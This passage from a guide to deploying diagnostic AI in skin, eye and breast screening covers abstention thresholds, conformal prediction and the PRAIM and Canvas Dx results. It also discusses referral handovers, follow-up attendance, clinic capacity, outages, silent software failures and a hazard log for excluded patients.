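| 2 | 98% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 96% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 95% | Wrong | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 91% | Right | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 86% | Right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 78% | Right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 70% | Wrong | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 61% | Right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 55% | Wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the error-coverage curve. With no threshold, three of the ten answers are wrong. A threshold of 75% sends patients 8, 9 and 10 to a clinician and cuts the error rate to one in seven. Raising the threshold to 95% increases the error rate to one in four, because the device withholds three more answers, all of them correct, and still gives the wrong answer for patient 4. If patient 4 has a rare tumour that the model classifies as benign with high confidence, no reasonable threshold will help.

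A real curve needs hundreds of cases, and a buyer should ask for separate curves for missed disease and false alarms. It also matters whether the supplier counts patients whose images fail the quality check. If 20% of patients' images fail and the curve leaves those patients out, 70% coverage on the curve is only 56% of the patients who came.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold with a guarantee. The device returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set should contain the right label for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%.

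The manufacturer first needs a calibration sample, a group of patients with confirmed diagnoses whom it did not use to train the model. For each of them, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high value means that the model did badly. With 99 patients and a target of 90%, the manufacturer sorts these values from low to high and takes the 90th. (In general, for n patients, it takes the value at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.)

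If the 90th value is 0.70, the set for a new patient includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A lesion with probabilities of 95% for "benign" and 5% for "melanoma" gets only the label "benign". A lesion with probabilities of 60% and 40% gets both labels, which means the device has in effect abstained and the patient needs a clinician.

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so the error rate can be higher in some groups. Suppose a service has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have melanoma, and the sets contain the right label for 900. This meets a 90% guarantee, but the 100 failures might include 30 of the 50 melanomas. If 300 patients got both labels, which can't be wrong when there are only two possible diagnoses, all 100 failures are among the 700 who got a single answer, an error rate of 14.3%. Calibrating each diagnosis separately would fix the problem with melanoma,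 provided the manufacturer has enough melanomas to calibrate on.

The guarantee also assumes that new patients come from the same population as the calibration sample. If that sample contained no moles on soles, the 0.70 reflects how the model performs on other skin. On soles, the model might give the right label a low probability much more often, and the sets would then miss the diagnosis in more than 10% of cases. The sets would always miss a Merkel cell carcinoma, because DERM has no label for it. Recalibrating on a sample that includes soles would restore the guarantee for the new mix of patients, but again only on average.

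### PRAIM: mammograms without a label

The German PRAIM study tested a form of abstention in routine breast screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, Vara MG, tagged examinations it rated very unsuspicious as "normal". If it rated an examination very suspicious but a radiologist using its viewer read it as clear, a "safety net" alerted the radiologist. The software left examinations between these two extremes unlabelled.

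| Software's output | Examinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | 262,055 | 56.7% |
| No label | 192,664 | 41.7% |
| Safety net | 7,099 | 1.5% |

The "no label" row is the total minus the other two rows, assuming that no examination was in both. Radiologists read these mammograms as usual. Two radiologists also read every mammogram tagged "normal", so an abstention did not change a woman's care pathway or delay her result.

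With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.7, and they recalled slightly fewer women. These figures come from a statistical model, because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some read the "normal" examinations in its viewer and switched to another program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence. The researchers' affiliations include Vara.

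Radiologists found cancer in 45 women whose mammograms the software had tagged "normal". As with patient 4 in the example, the software gave a confident wrong answer for these women, which abstention could not prevent. There may be more such cases, since cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed would appear only in later follow-up.

In the group read with the software, 20 of the 45 cancers would have been missed if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms, while the safety net led to 204 diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that a service that skipped those mammograms would still find 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading. That is a reasonable argument for skipping them, although the women whose cancers would be missed are not the ones who would benefit. The study reported results only by age, breast density and screening round, so it does not show whether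 a "normal" tag is as reliable for a woman with implants.

### Canvas Dx: no result for two-thirds of children

Canvas Dx helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to 6 years who may have a developmental delay. It combines answers from a parent, a clinician and analysts who watch videos of the child, and produces a number between 1 and 6. The result is positive if the number is above an upper threshold and negative if it is below a lower one, and the device gives no result if the number falls between them.

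The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid Validation Study*, gives the results for 425 children who also saw a specialist:

| | Autism | No autism |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 |
| No result | 58 | 232 |

The device gave no result for 290 children, or 68%. The FDA stated in its public announcement that the device was accurate in 98.4% of patients with autism, which is 63 of the 64 who got a result. The device identified 52% of all 122 children with autism.

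One in five of the children who got no result had autism, so a clinician should not take "no result" as mild reassurance. The summary recommends further standardised testing for these children. The device may still be useful, since it gave about a third of all the children an answer, and only one of its 57 negative results was wrong. But a clinic that bought it to shorten the queue for specialist assessment would still have to find appointments for most children.

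According to Innolitics, a later clearance labels the third output "Indeterminate" and allows the manufacturer to update the model and its performance thresholds. The share of cases without a result may therefore no longer be 68%, so a buyer should ask for the current figure.

### CoDoC: choosing between the software and the clinician

PRAIM and Canvas Dx abstain without estimating whether a clinician would do any better on the same case. In 2023, researchers at Google published CoDoC, a system that took the clinician's accuracy into account. It learned from past cases that included the AI's confidence score, a clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. For each range of scores, it estimated whether the AI or the clinician was more often right, and then assigned new cases in that range to whichever was more accurate.

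Suppose that, for scores in the middle range, the AI was right in 70 of 100 past cases and clinicians were right in 85. CoDoC would send such cases to a clinician. If clinicians had also been right in only 70, referring the cases would gain little. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scans, found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the software was better at diagnosing early scarring. A system that combined the two reduced the number of scans needing a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%.

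CoDoC used the AI's score and did not analyze the image. If the AI had given an out-of-scope case a confident score, CoDoC would have handled it like any other case with that score.

### Why written exclusions still need their own check

A device that abstains when uncertain can replace some of the human reading of clear cases, if a service accepts the errors that remain among its confident answers. But abstention can't enforce an exclusion list. Canvas Dx abstains more often than it answers, yet its label warns that results may be unreliable in children with conditions such as deafness, blindness or epilepsy. A deaf child may not turn when someone calls their name. An analyst watching a video of the child could record this as a sign of autism, and the device could then return a confident "positive".

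Some exclusion criteria, such as pregnancy or being under 18, may not be detectable from the image, so the clinic still has to ask the patient or check the record.

A detector may pick up a visible exclusion, such as the ridged skin of a sole, but the manufacturer would have to test it on photographs of soles and publish how many it stopped. Even then, the detector works better as an addition to the existing check than as a replacement.

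In the earlier hypothetical service of 10,000 women, a person reviewed the cases with a blank implant field, but 10 of the 200 women with implants still went undetected. Suppose a detector catches 60% of mammograms with implants and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would miss 80 of the 200 women if used alone. If added after the existing check, it would probably catch 6 of the remaining 10, but it would also flag about 490 women without implants, each of whom would then need a second human reader.

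## Sending excluded patients to a clinician

A clinic can exclude every unsuitable patient from AI assessment and still fail to get most of them to a clinician. *A 15 month experience with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program* (Benjamin, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, where eye specialists, without AI, read retinal photographs taken in a primary care clinic. In 15 months the specialists requested 357 referrals, 196 of them because they could not assess at least one eye. Staff booked 60 appointments, and 33 patients came.

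Half the photographs went unread for more than 23 days. Staff then phoned the patient once and, if nobody answered, mailed a letter asking them to make an appointment. Benjamin and colleagues concluded this was probably not enough and suggested appointing a coordinator. Twenty-two patients came in even though their photographs had shown no retinopathy or had been unreadable, and three of them had severe or proliferative disease.

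### What a handover has to contain

An effective handover has six parts. The table shows each part, with invented dates, for the man with the cataract, whose photographs were still unreadable after dilating drops.

| Part | Entry in his record |
|---|---|
| Status | Not assessed: photographs unreadable after dilation |
| Owner | The screening coordinator, by name, and a named deputy |
| Destination | Slit-lamp clinic |
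| Deadline | Examination by 24 March, three weeks after the photographs |
| Message to the patient | Nurse explained on 3 March and gave him the letter |
| Confirmation | Open until the examination report arrives |

The status must make sense to someone who sees nothing else in the record. One possible wording is:

> NOT ASSESSED. The software gave no result because the photographs were unreadable after dilation. This is not a normal result. An eye examination is needed by 24 March.

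If a record has only a "retinopathy: yes/no" field, staff may leave it blank for this man, and the next doctor may read the blank as a "no". A disease score can mislead in the same way. Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* that the disease model they built for a hospital in Navarre, Spain, can return a negative answer when the retina is barely visible. Their system therefore recommends referral whenever it cannot grade the central photograph, whatever the disease score, and the worklist has a separate "non-gradable" category.

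The status also needs a rule for patients with one readable eye. Dahlan, Suman and colleagues (2023), in *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging*, used a sensible rule that prevented a negative result based on only one eye. A patient with one healthy eye and one unreadable eye counted as "indeterminate", and a patient with retinopathy in one eye counted as positive even if the other was unreadable. Whichever rule a clinic uses, "not assessed" should leave the patient's annual eye check reminder on.

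The Bronx programme advised patients with indeterminate results to attend an appointment by the same deadline as patients with severe disease. It had no such rule for patients whom staff could not photograph at all. Their primary care doctors decided whether to refer them, so the people with the cloudiest eyes may have had the least certain access to a specialist.

Confirmation means evidence that a clinician saw the patient. A sent referral or a booked appointment isn't enough. The clinic's own records may be incomplete, because patients can go elsewhere. In a Californian programme, *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023) found that 69.2% of 279 patients with a positive AI result saw an ophthalmologist within 90 days, but only 35.5% of the 279 did so at the university's own eye institute. A coordinator who checked only the institute's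 records would have chased about 94 people who had already seen an ophthalmologist.

The letter should give the patient an appointment, not ask him to arrange one. It could read:

> We photographed your eyes on 3 March to look for damage from diabetes. The photographs were not clear enough to tell whether you have any. This is not an all-clear, because some people with unclear photographs have an eye problem that needs treatment. We have booked an eye examination for you at 10.20 on 17 March at the address below. You will have eye drops that blur your sight for a few hours, so please do not drive. If you cannot come, call Anna Reid on the number below and she will find another time. If your sight gets worse, or you notice new floaters or flashes, call the eye emergency line the same day instead of waiting for this appointment.

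The sentence about treatment is worth including, even though it may worry some people who turn out to be healthy. A patient who reads only that the photographs were unclear may blame the camera and not see a clinician.

### Eyes: dilate, read, then examine

Digital Diagnostics' label for LumineticsCore requires an immediate retest or referral after any test without a result. It warns that a patient without a result who has already had dilating drops may have serious eye disease. Asking the man with the cataract to come back next month for more photographs would not follow the label. The label sets no deadline for the examination, so the clinic must set one.

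Evidence from Pittsburgh supports the warning. Bonilla-Escobar, Eibel and colleagues (2024), in *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh*, studied 7,733 examinations that ophthalmologists had read without AI, of which 938 were indeterminate. An eye specialist saw 317 of these patients within a year and found sight-threatening retinopathy in 12.6%, compared with 5.6% of all the examinations in the programme. Of the 317, 36% had cataract, 13% had glaucoma and 36% had normal eyes. The 64% reported in the abstract as having a "vision-threatening disease" includes everyone with any finding, even mild retinopathy. People who had noticed a problem may have been more likely to attend, so disease could be less common among all 938.

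Dilating the pupils on the spot gives many patients a result before they leave. Mehra and colleagues tested this at the Mayo Clinic in *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis*. Staff photographed 1,052 adults in primary care, gave drops to those whose photographs IDx-DR could not read, and tried again. A human also read every photograph. Seminara, in *Reliable AI System for DR Screening*, gives the results:

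| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Readable without drops | 580 |
| Unreadable without drops | 472 |
| Given drops | 440 |
| Readable in the end | 965 |
| Still without a result | 87 |

Of the 440 people who had the drops, 385 therefore got a result. The 87 people without a result were the 55 whose photographs were still unreadable after the drops and the 32 who never had them.

Human readers found no disease that the software had missed. Since they confirmed only about 38 cases, the software's true sensitivity against their readings could be as low as 91%. Human reading was more useful for removing false alarms. Of the 138 patients the software flagged, about 100 could have avoided a referral for retinopathy if the clinic had waited for the human reading.

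Without dilating drops, 31.0% of patients aged 70 or over had readable photographs, compared with 61.9% of younger patients. A clinic could dilate older patients' pupils from the start to spare them a failed first round of photographs, though about three in ten would then have drops they did not need. Other clinics may need drops much less often. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports a programme in which 93.6% of screenings succeeded and 1.56% required dilation.

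Dilation lengthens the visit, blurs sight for some hours, and carries a small risk of acute glaucoma. Benjamin and colleagues also doubted whether primary care staff would be comfortable giving dilating drops with no eye specialist in the building. A clinic that cannot give the drops needs more appointments elsewhere.

The next step is for a person to read the photographs that the software rejected. The patient doesn't have to travel for this, and ophthalmologists in Brant and colleagues' study could read at least 37% of the photographs ARDA had rejected. In Navarre, an ophthalmologist remotely reviews unreadable cases, along with the patient's history and blood sugar, and decides whether the patient needs to come in. If human readers could grade the photographs of 37% of the 87 patients left over at the Mayo Clinic, about 55 would still need an examination. The true number would probably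 be higher, because most of the 87 had unreadable photographs even after drops.

Those patients need someone to look into the eye directly. The NHS diabetic eye screening programme in England runs slit-lamp clinics for people whose photographs are too unclear to assess. The examiner dilates the pupils and views the retina through the slit lamp's microscope and a lens, and can often see past a cataract that spoils a photograph. The patient can return to the same clinic for the next check, which avoids more failed photographs. If the cataract is too dense even for the slit lamp, the patient needs to be seen in a hospital eye department. The disadvantages are the cost of a trained examiner and the extra visit, which some patients will miss.

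### Skin and breast

A skin service can send excluded patients either for remote review by a dermatologist or to a face-to-face appointment. Remote review is usually quicker and cheaper, but only if the dermatologist can reach a decision from the photograph. Suppose remote review takes 5 days, an appointment takes 14, and the dermatologist can settle 60% of cases remotely. Sending everyone for remote review first gives an average wait of 10.6 days (5 days, plus 14 more for 40% of patients). If the dermatologist can settle none, the wait is 19 days, five days longer than going straight to an appointment. With these waiting times, remote review saves time on average only if it settles more than about 36% of cases.

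The route should therefore depend on why DERM cannot assess the lesion. A mole that is too large for the image, or one on the ear whose photographs the software keeps rejecting as blurred, can go for remote review, because a dermatologist may be able to judge a photograph that DERM cannot. The mole on the sole and a child's mole should both go straight to a face-to-face appointment. Experts told NICE that dermatologists do not assess soles from photographs.

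An excluded patient should also keep her place in the queue. In England, the NHS aims to tell people within 28 days of an urgent referral whether they have cancer. If a service closed the woman's referral when DERM excluded her and opened a new one for the dermatologist, her recorded wait would be shorter than her actual wait.

In breast screening, two human readers assess the mammograms that a woman with implants has already had. She therefore has no extra appointment to miss, and she needs no special letter unless her result is late. Her case needs one more human read than an eligible woman's. The main danger is that software that normally closes a case after one human read and one AI result might count "no result" as the second opinion. The software should require two human reads before it releases her result.

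| Route | Delay | Main cost | How patients get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes: drops and new photographs | Usually less than an hour | Staff time, blurred sight | Patient refuses drops or leaves |
| Eyes: human reading | Hours to weeks | A reader's time | Nobody reads the photograph |
| Eyes: slit-lamp clinic | The wait for an appointment | A trained examiner and a visit | Patient isn't booked or doesn't attend |
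| Skin: remote review | Days, then a second wait if undecided | A dermatologist's time | The case sits unread |
| Skin: face to face | The wait for an appointment | A full appointment | Patient isn't booked or doesn't attend |
| Breast: two readers | The reading queue | One extra read | The system closes the case after one read |

### How many patients attend

Two reviews conclude that more patients attend follow-up after AI screening. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI-assisted screening as after the usual arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The absolute difference was 24 percentage points. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal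 assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also reports 1.89, but as an odds ratio that combines attendance at the screening itself with attendance at an eye clinic afterwards. For eye clinics alone, the odds ratio was 4.04.

The software may explain only part of the effect, because several programmes introduced reminders, telephone calls or patient education at the same time. Leigh and colleagues also rate the certainty of the evidence as low, because the size of the effect varied widely between studies and studies with less favourable results may have gone unpublished. A trial in Rwanda, included in both reviews, isolated the effect of giving patients their results sooner. All the patients had a positive AI result, and attendance was 51.5% among those told immediately and 39.6% among those told three to five days later.

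Neither review shows how many patients attend a follow-up appointment after getting no result. Leigh and colleagues report that three of the six studies they reviewed counted ungradable images as referrals, two excluded them, and one had none. Of the programmes below, only Pittsburgh's, which did not use AI, reported attendance separately for patients with no result and patients with a positive result.

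| Programme | Reader | Attended after a positive result | Attended after no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Ophthalmologists | 42.2% within six months | 24.7% within six months |
| Bronx | Ophthalmologists | 61% to 71% by the end of the study, depending on severity | Not reported |
| California | IDx-DR | 69.2% within 90 days | Not reported |
| Rwanda, immediate result | Cybersight AI | 51.5% | Excluded from the study |
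| US primary care clinic | EyeArt | 55.4% within a year | Included in the 55.4% |
| Thailand | ARDA | 89.1% | Included in the 89.1% |

In Pittsburgh, the patients without a result also took longer to attend, with a median of 69 days compared with 46.5 for those with sight-threatening retinopathy. Attendance among patients without a result was low even though staff tried to telephone each patient at least three times, left voicemail messages and sent a letter. Some patients may have seen specialists whose records the researchers did not have, but that would affect both groups. A hospital using the formula for pathway sensitivity should not assume that patients without a result will attend as often as patients with a positive one.

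*Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with Automated Retinal Image Analysis* (Liu, Gibson and colleagues, 2020) is a study of the US clinic in the table. Attendance there was 32.6% after three months and 55.4% after a year, so a hospital comparing programmes has to check the time limit as well as the percentage. The University of Wisconsin's summary of a Johns Hopkins study of 3,745 adults also doesn't give separate attendance figures for patients with positive and non-diagnostic results, though the AI programme referred both groups.

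The Thai figure is encouraging. Leigh and colleagues report that 58.3% of the images in that study were ungradable, so many of the 129 patients referred may have had no result. If half of them had no result, at least 78% of that half would have attended, even if it included every patient who missed the appointment. The programme sent automatic reminders to patients' phones a few days before the appointment.

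A comparison at Temple suggests that the place of screening matters too. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that 42.5% of retinal photographs from nine primary care settings were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from two ophthalmology clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, and some of their pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains. The ophthalmology clinics used a photographer trained in eye imaging. Madelyn Class, a medical student, presented the results at a research conference in 2024.

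The follow-up rates were 58% in primary care and 80% in the ophthalmology clinics, but MDedge does not specify whether they refer to patients with a positive result, no result, or both. People already at an eye clinic may also find it easier to return to one, so these rates do not show how often an unreadable photograph led to a missed examination. Still, primary care clinics may have about three times as many unreadable photographs, and perhaps a less reliable way of getting those patients seen.

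### When there are too few appointments

Better attendance helps only if the clinic has appointments to offer. Suppose a screening service sends 50 excluded patients a week to a slit-lamp clinic with 40 appointments a week. The queue grows by 10 a week. After 12 weeks it reaches 120, and the service starts to miss a three-week deadline. After 26 weeks, 260 people are waiting, and someone who joins then will wait six and a half weeks.

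Raising the number of appointments to 50 a week would stop the queue from growing but leave 260 people in it. Clearing it in another 26 weeks would take 60 appointments a week. Even then, the clinic needs some spare capacity, because appointments left unfilled in a quiet week can't be saved for a busy one.

Missed appointments make the queue harder to interpret. If one patient in five fails to attend, the clinic loses eight appointments a week, or 208 over the 26 weeks. The queue reaches 468 if the clinic rebooks these patients and stays at 260 if it discharges them, but either way 468 people have not had an examination.

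If sight-threatening retinopathy were as common in this queue as it was among the indeterminate patients seen in Pittsburgh, about 33 of the 260 patients would have it, so the order in which they are seen matters. People with new symptoms need urgent care and should not join the queue. Within the queue, it makes sense to prioritize patients whose photographs were unreadable even with drops and those who have gone longest without an eye examination.

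The cheapest remedy may be to use drops so that fewer patients need to be sent. If the 50 patients have not had drops, and drops work as well as they did at the Mayo Clinic, about 41 of them will get a result the same day. About six of the 41 will test positive. Those six and the nine who still have no result will need appointments, so the clinic will need about 15 a week instead of 50. More than six could test positive, since people who need drops tend to be older and may have more disease.

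### Where the savings can come from

Managers may want to pay for the device by cutting the hours of the staff whose workload it reduces, but those staff often also see the excluded patients. If a dermatology service halves its clinics because DERM clears half of the eligible lesions, it will have too few appointments for the patients DERM cannot assess.

Counting patients also overstates the time saved, because the software tends to clear the easy cases. In a hypothetical clinic, 40 of 100 patients have an obviously harmless mole and take a dermatologist 6 minutes each, while the other 60 take 12 minutes each. If the software clears the 40 easy cases, the dermatologist sees 40% fewer patients but saves only 240 of 960 minutes, or 25%.

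In eye screening, the savings may go to patients and their carers rather than to the clinic. Atta reports that the cost per diagnosed case was about 52% lower with AI screening than with referral by a physician, largely because patients and carers had lower indirect costs. Those savings benefit them, but a hospital can't use the money to pay for a slit-lamp examiner. A primary care clinic may also benefit from the device while a separate eye clinic pays to examine the patients whose photographs were unreadable. The contract between the two clinics should cover those appointments.

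A hospital that never reduces or redeploys staff time will get little financial return from the device, but it would be safer to redeploy staff before cutting posts. The people whose reading the software replaces could hold the extra clinics for excluded patients, if they have the right skills. After several months of live use, the hospital will know how many excluded patients arrive each week and how long they wait, and can then decide how much staff time it can spare. In breast screening, it also has to keep enough readers for women with implants, for arbitration, and for days when the software is not working.

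### When the whole system is down

During an outage, no patient gets a result from the device, so clinicians may be sent as many patients in one morning as they normally are in a month. How soon staff must start sending patients to a clinician depends on whether the patient is waiting.

| Service | When to switch | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Before the first patient is due to leave | Take the photographs, check them by eye, store them, and explain that the result will come later |
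| Skin | The same day | Send the photographs to a dermatologist, or book an appointment |
| Breast | When waiting would delay result letters | Assign a second human reader |

The eye clinic has the hardest task because it loses the automatic quality check as well as the analysis. If a photograph is found to be unreadable after the patient has gone home, the patient has to return. The photographer should open each picture at full size and retake it more readily than usual. Staff in all three services should still ask the eligibility questions and record the answers, because the software may analyse the images once the fault is fixed, after the patient has left.

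A short software outage in breast screening does little harm if human readers are available. Suppose a centre screens 200 women a day and a read takes one minute. Three days without the software add 600 reads, or 10 hours of work, which existing staff could probably absorb over the following week. A month of 20 working days adds 4,000 reads, or about 67 hours. A centre that no longer has second readers would then have to choose between late results and single reading. The hospital should agree in advance who will do the extra reads, and test the arrangement by switching the software off for a day.

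The clinic's own computers may fail too. Staff then need a printed exclusion list, the telephone numbers for referring patients to a clinician, and a paper log of every patient they see. The routing program should send mammograms to two human readers if it cannot reach the AI software, and no system should issue a discharge letter while a result is missing.

When the service returns, the coordinator compares the list of patients seen during the outage with the list of results. Each patient should have either a result or an entry in the human pathway, with a named person responsible and a deadline. Some may have both, because a clinician examined them before the software processed their stored images. If the software's result differs from the clinician's finding, a clinician should settle the case before anyone writes to the patient. A late negative result from the software should not cancel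 an appointment that a clinician has already judged necessary.

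## Finding excluded patients who were missed or wrongly cleared

Staff usually notice when the whole system is down, but they are less likely to notice that one patient's photograph never left the clinic, or that the software has cleared a patient it should not have assessed. The table lists five such failures.

| Failure | Chain of events | Sign that reveals it | Control that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
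| The software analyses and clears an excluded patient | Nobody records the body site, staff submit a mole on the sole, DERM labels it benign, and the system sends a discharge letter | A cleared patient later has a cancer diagnosis, or an audit of accepted cases finds an excluded site | A compulsory body-site field that blocks submission |
| Someone reads a missing result as normal | The software gives no result, the field stays blank, and the next doctor takes the blank for a "no" | A closed case has no result from the software or a clinician | A "not assessed" status, and no letter without a result |
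| A referral never leads to an examination | The photographs fail, the clinic sends a referral, and nobody books it or the patient does not come | A referral is still open after its deadline | A coordinator who closes the case only when the examination report arrives |
| Repeated retakes delay care | The software rejects a picture, staff try again and then rebook, and weeks pass | The record shows many attempts, or a long gap since the first one | A limit on attempts, followed by referral |
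| The software stops receiving cases | A login expires or a firewall setting changes, and images stop arriving | There are fewer results than examinations | A daily comparison with the appointment list, and an alarm when results stop |

Some of these signs appear much sooner than others. Staff can discover a broken connection the same morning if their system checks for missing results. A wrongly cleared melanoma may go unnoticed until the patient returns with a larger lesion, so the clinic has to look for such cases before then.

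### When DERM returns nothing

Skin Analytics has separate troubleshooting entries for the "System error" message and for no response. A "System error" usually comes from a login problem or a bug in the link between the clinic's system and DERM. Staff can at least see the message and call the IT department or the company that maintains the clinic's system.

The other entry is for staff who get no response, usually because the connection dropped or nobody clicked submit, though a firewall can also block the image. It advises staff to contact IT "if you see this message", but no message appears in these cases.

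Suppose a photographer sees 20 patients in a morning and presses submit for 19 of them. DERM receives 19 requests and returns 19 results, so Skin Analytics has no sign of a problem. Only the clinic's own records include the twentieth patient. Skin Analytics expects an analysis to take less than 20 seconds, so the clinic's system could alert staff when a photograph has had no result for two minutes. The timer has to start when the photographer saves the picture, because if it started when someone pressed submit, it would never start for the twentieth patient.

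Radiology has more steps that can fail. SIIM's *Effective Strategies for Post-Production Monitoring of AI Algorithms in Radiology* describes how Penn Medicine, a US hospital group, checks abdominal CT scans for fatty liver disease. The patient record system sends a message to the image archive, the archive triggers the AI server to process the scan, and the server's findings go into the radiologist's reporting software. Counting the cases at each step helps locate a fault. If 400 eligible scans reach the archive and the server processes 310, the fault is between the archive and the server.

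### Which failures have happened

Software can fail to pass on patients' data for a long time without anyone noticing, as happened in a heart-monitoring service. Patients wear a device that records their ECG at home, Philips' Monitoring Service Application processes the recordings, and technicians review the events. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, some events received between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician. They included abnormal rhythms that an algorithm had identified and that should have triggered an alert to the patient's doctor. The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault, though these reports do not prove that the fault caused the harm. The FDA does not describe the software as AI, but an AI device that sends its results to people for review could fail in the same way.

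The cause was a disabled analysis step. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) attributes this to "use error" and lists 41,282 customers. Philips' *MCT update* calls it a software configuration issue that the company itself identified. Comparing events received with events reviewed each day might have exposed it much earlier.

The correction also required a lot of work from doctors, who had to log in to a website, look through a list of affected patients and choose whose recordings Philips should reprocess. The FDA notes that Philips would not use its routine channels to alert practices to newly found urgent events, and that doctors were responsible for informing patients. So an urgent event could stay undiscovered if a practice never logged in.

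The same failure affected Mia, a breast screening AI, when a coding error in Aberdeen kept 4,992 women's images from reaching it. There is no sign that the error harmed the women.

The closest documented parallels to someone reading a missing AI result as normal come from ordinary radiology software. In August 2025, Change Healthcare recalled a version of its software because radiology reports might not display in full, according to the FDA. RecallCheck's *vRad PACS with Mammography* records a 2023 recall of a system that intermittently failed to show current images to the radiologist reading them remotely. Both faults could make an incomplete record look complete. A doctor could plausibly misread a blank AI field in the same way, but these recalls do not show that this has happened.

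There is some direct evidence that software has cleared patients it should not have assessed. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, DERM labelled two melanoma deposits benign, and a panel later judged that neither had been suitable for the service. Several retinal systems have also accepted photographs that people could not read. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) includes an appendix on the misdiagnosis of children when AI is applied outside its intended use, so radiologists recognise the risk in their field.

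Uncompleted referrals are well documented because screening programmes publish attendance figures. At Temple University Hospital, 357 requested referrals led to 33 visits. Harm from repeatedly retaking photographs, by contrast, is only predicted here. Nurses in Thailand spent time on retakes, but this doesn't show that anyone's diagnosis was delayed as a result.

A lack of incident reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's adverse event data for about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing their safety. Wrongly cleared patients are especially likely to go unreported. If a woman gets a "benign" result at one hospital and a melanoma diagnosis at another a year later, the second hospital may not know that software was involved in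 the first result.

### A hazard log entry for the mole on the sole

A hazard analysis identifies possible failures before they happen. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers should identify each hazard, estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, control the risk, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They should choose a safer design over a protective barrier, and a barrier over a warning. For the mole on the sole, the safer design would be a model that can assess soles, and the barrier would be software that blocks attempts to assess them. DERM's exclusion list is a warning, so it protects the woman only if someone reads and acts on it.

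England has two further standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both require a clinical safety officer. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* explains that a manufacturer can keep its ISO 14971 file private as long as it discloses the remaining risks, for example in the instructions for use. But where DCB0129 applies, the manufacturer must give the hospital a clinical safety case report, which includes any controls it expects the hospital to put in place. The hospital then assesses its own setting under DCB0160.

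These standards do not cover software that is separate from any health IT system. DERM works through the clinic's system, so the standards probably apply to it, but the hospital's clinical safety officer should confirm this.

The NHS's *Clinical safety case report* lists the fields of one hazard log. An entry for the mole on the sole could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Field | Entry |
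|---|---|
| Hazard | DERM labels a melanoma on a palm or sole benign |
| Causes | Staff do not know the exclusion or do not record the body site, and DERM does not use the body site |
| Effect on the patient | Discharge from the urgent pathway, late diagnosis, possible death |
| Assumptions | Of 10,000 lesions a year, 200 are on palms or soles. Staff submit 10% of these by mistake. One in 20 of those is a melanoma, and DERM labels one in five of the melanomas benign |
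| Controls | A body-site field that blocks submission, and a clinician's review of every "benign" label |

If the written list were the only control, staff would submit 20 excluded lesions a year. One of them would be a melanoma, and DERM would miss one such melanoma every five years on average.

Many hospitals rate a risk by multiplying a severity score by a likelihood score, each from 1 to 5. ULH's *Item 13.1 Appendix IV Risk Scoring Guide* (2018), from an English hospital trust, scores the likelihood of an event as 4 if its chance is 10% to 50%, 3 if it is 1% to 10%, and 2 if it is 0.1% to 1%. The table applies these bands to the chance of at least one missed melanoma in a year. Severity is 5 throughout because the patient could die. The last column uses the grades of the Business Services Organisation (2026), part of Northern Ireland's health service.

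| Controls in place | Missed melanomas a year | Chance of at least one | Score | ULH grade | Northern Ireland grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written list only | 0.2 | 18% | 5 × 4 = 20 | Very high | Extreme |
| Body-site field that stops 90% of mistakes | 0.02 | 2% | 5 × 3 = 15 | High | Extreme |
| The same field, and a review that catches 80% of the rest | 0.004 | 0.4% | 5 × 2 = 10 | Moderate | High |

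The field and the review reduce the likelihood of a missed melanoma but not its severity, so the score cannot fall below 5. The final figure is also valid only if the two controls fail independently. If a photographer enters "ankle" for a mole on the sole, the field will not block it, and a reviewer who relies on the same field will miss the error too. The reviewer therefore needs a photograph that shows the whole foot.

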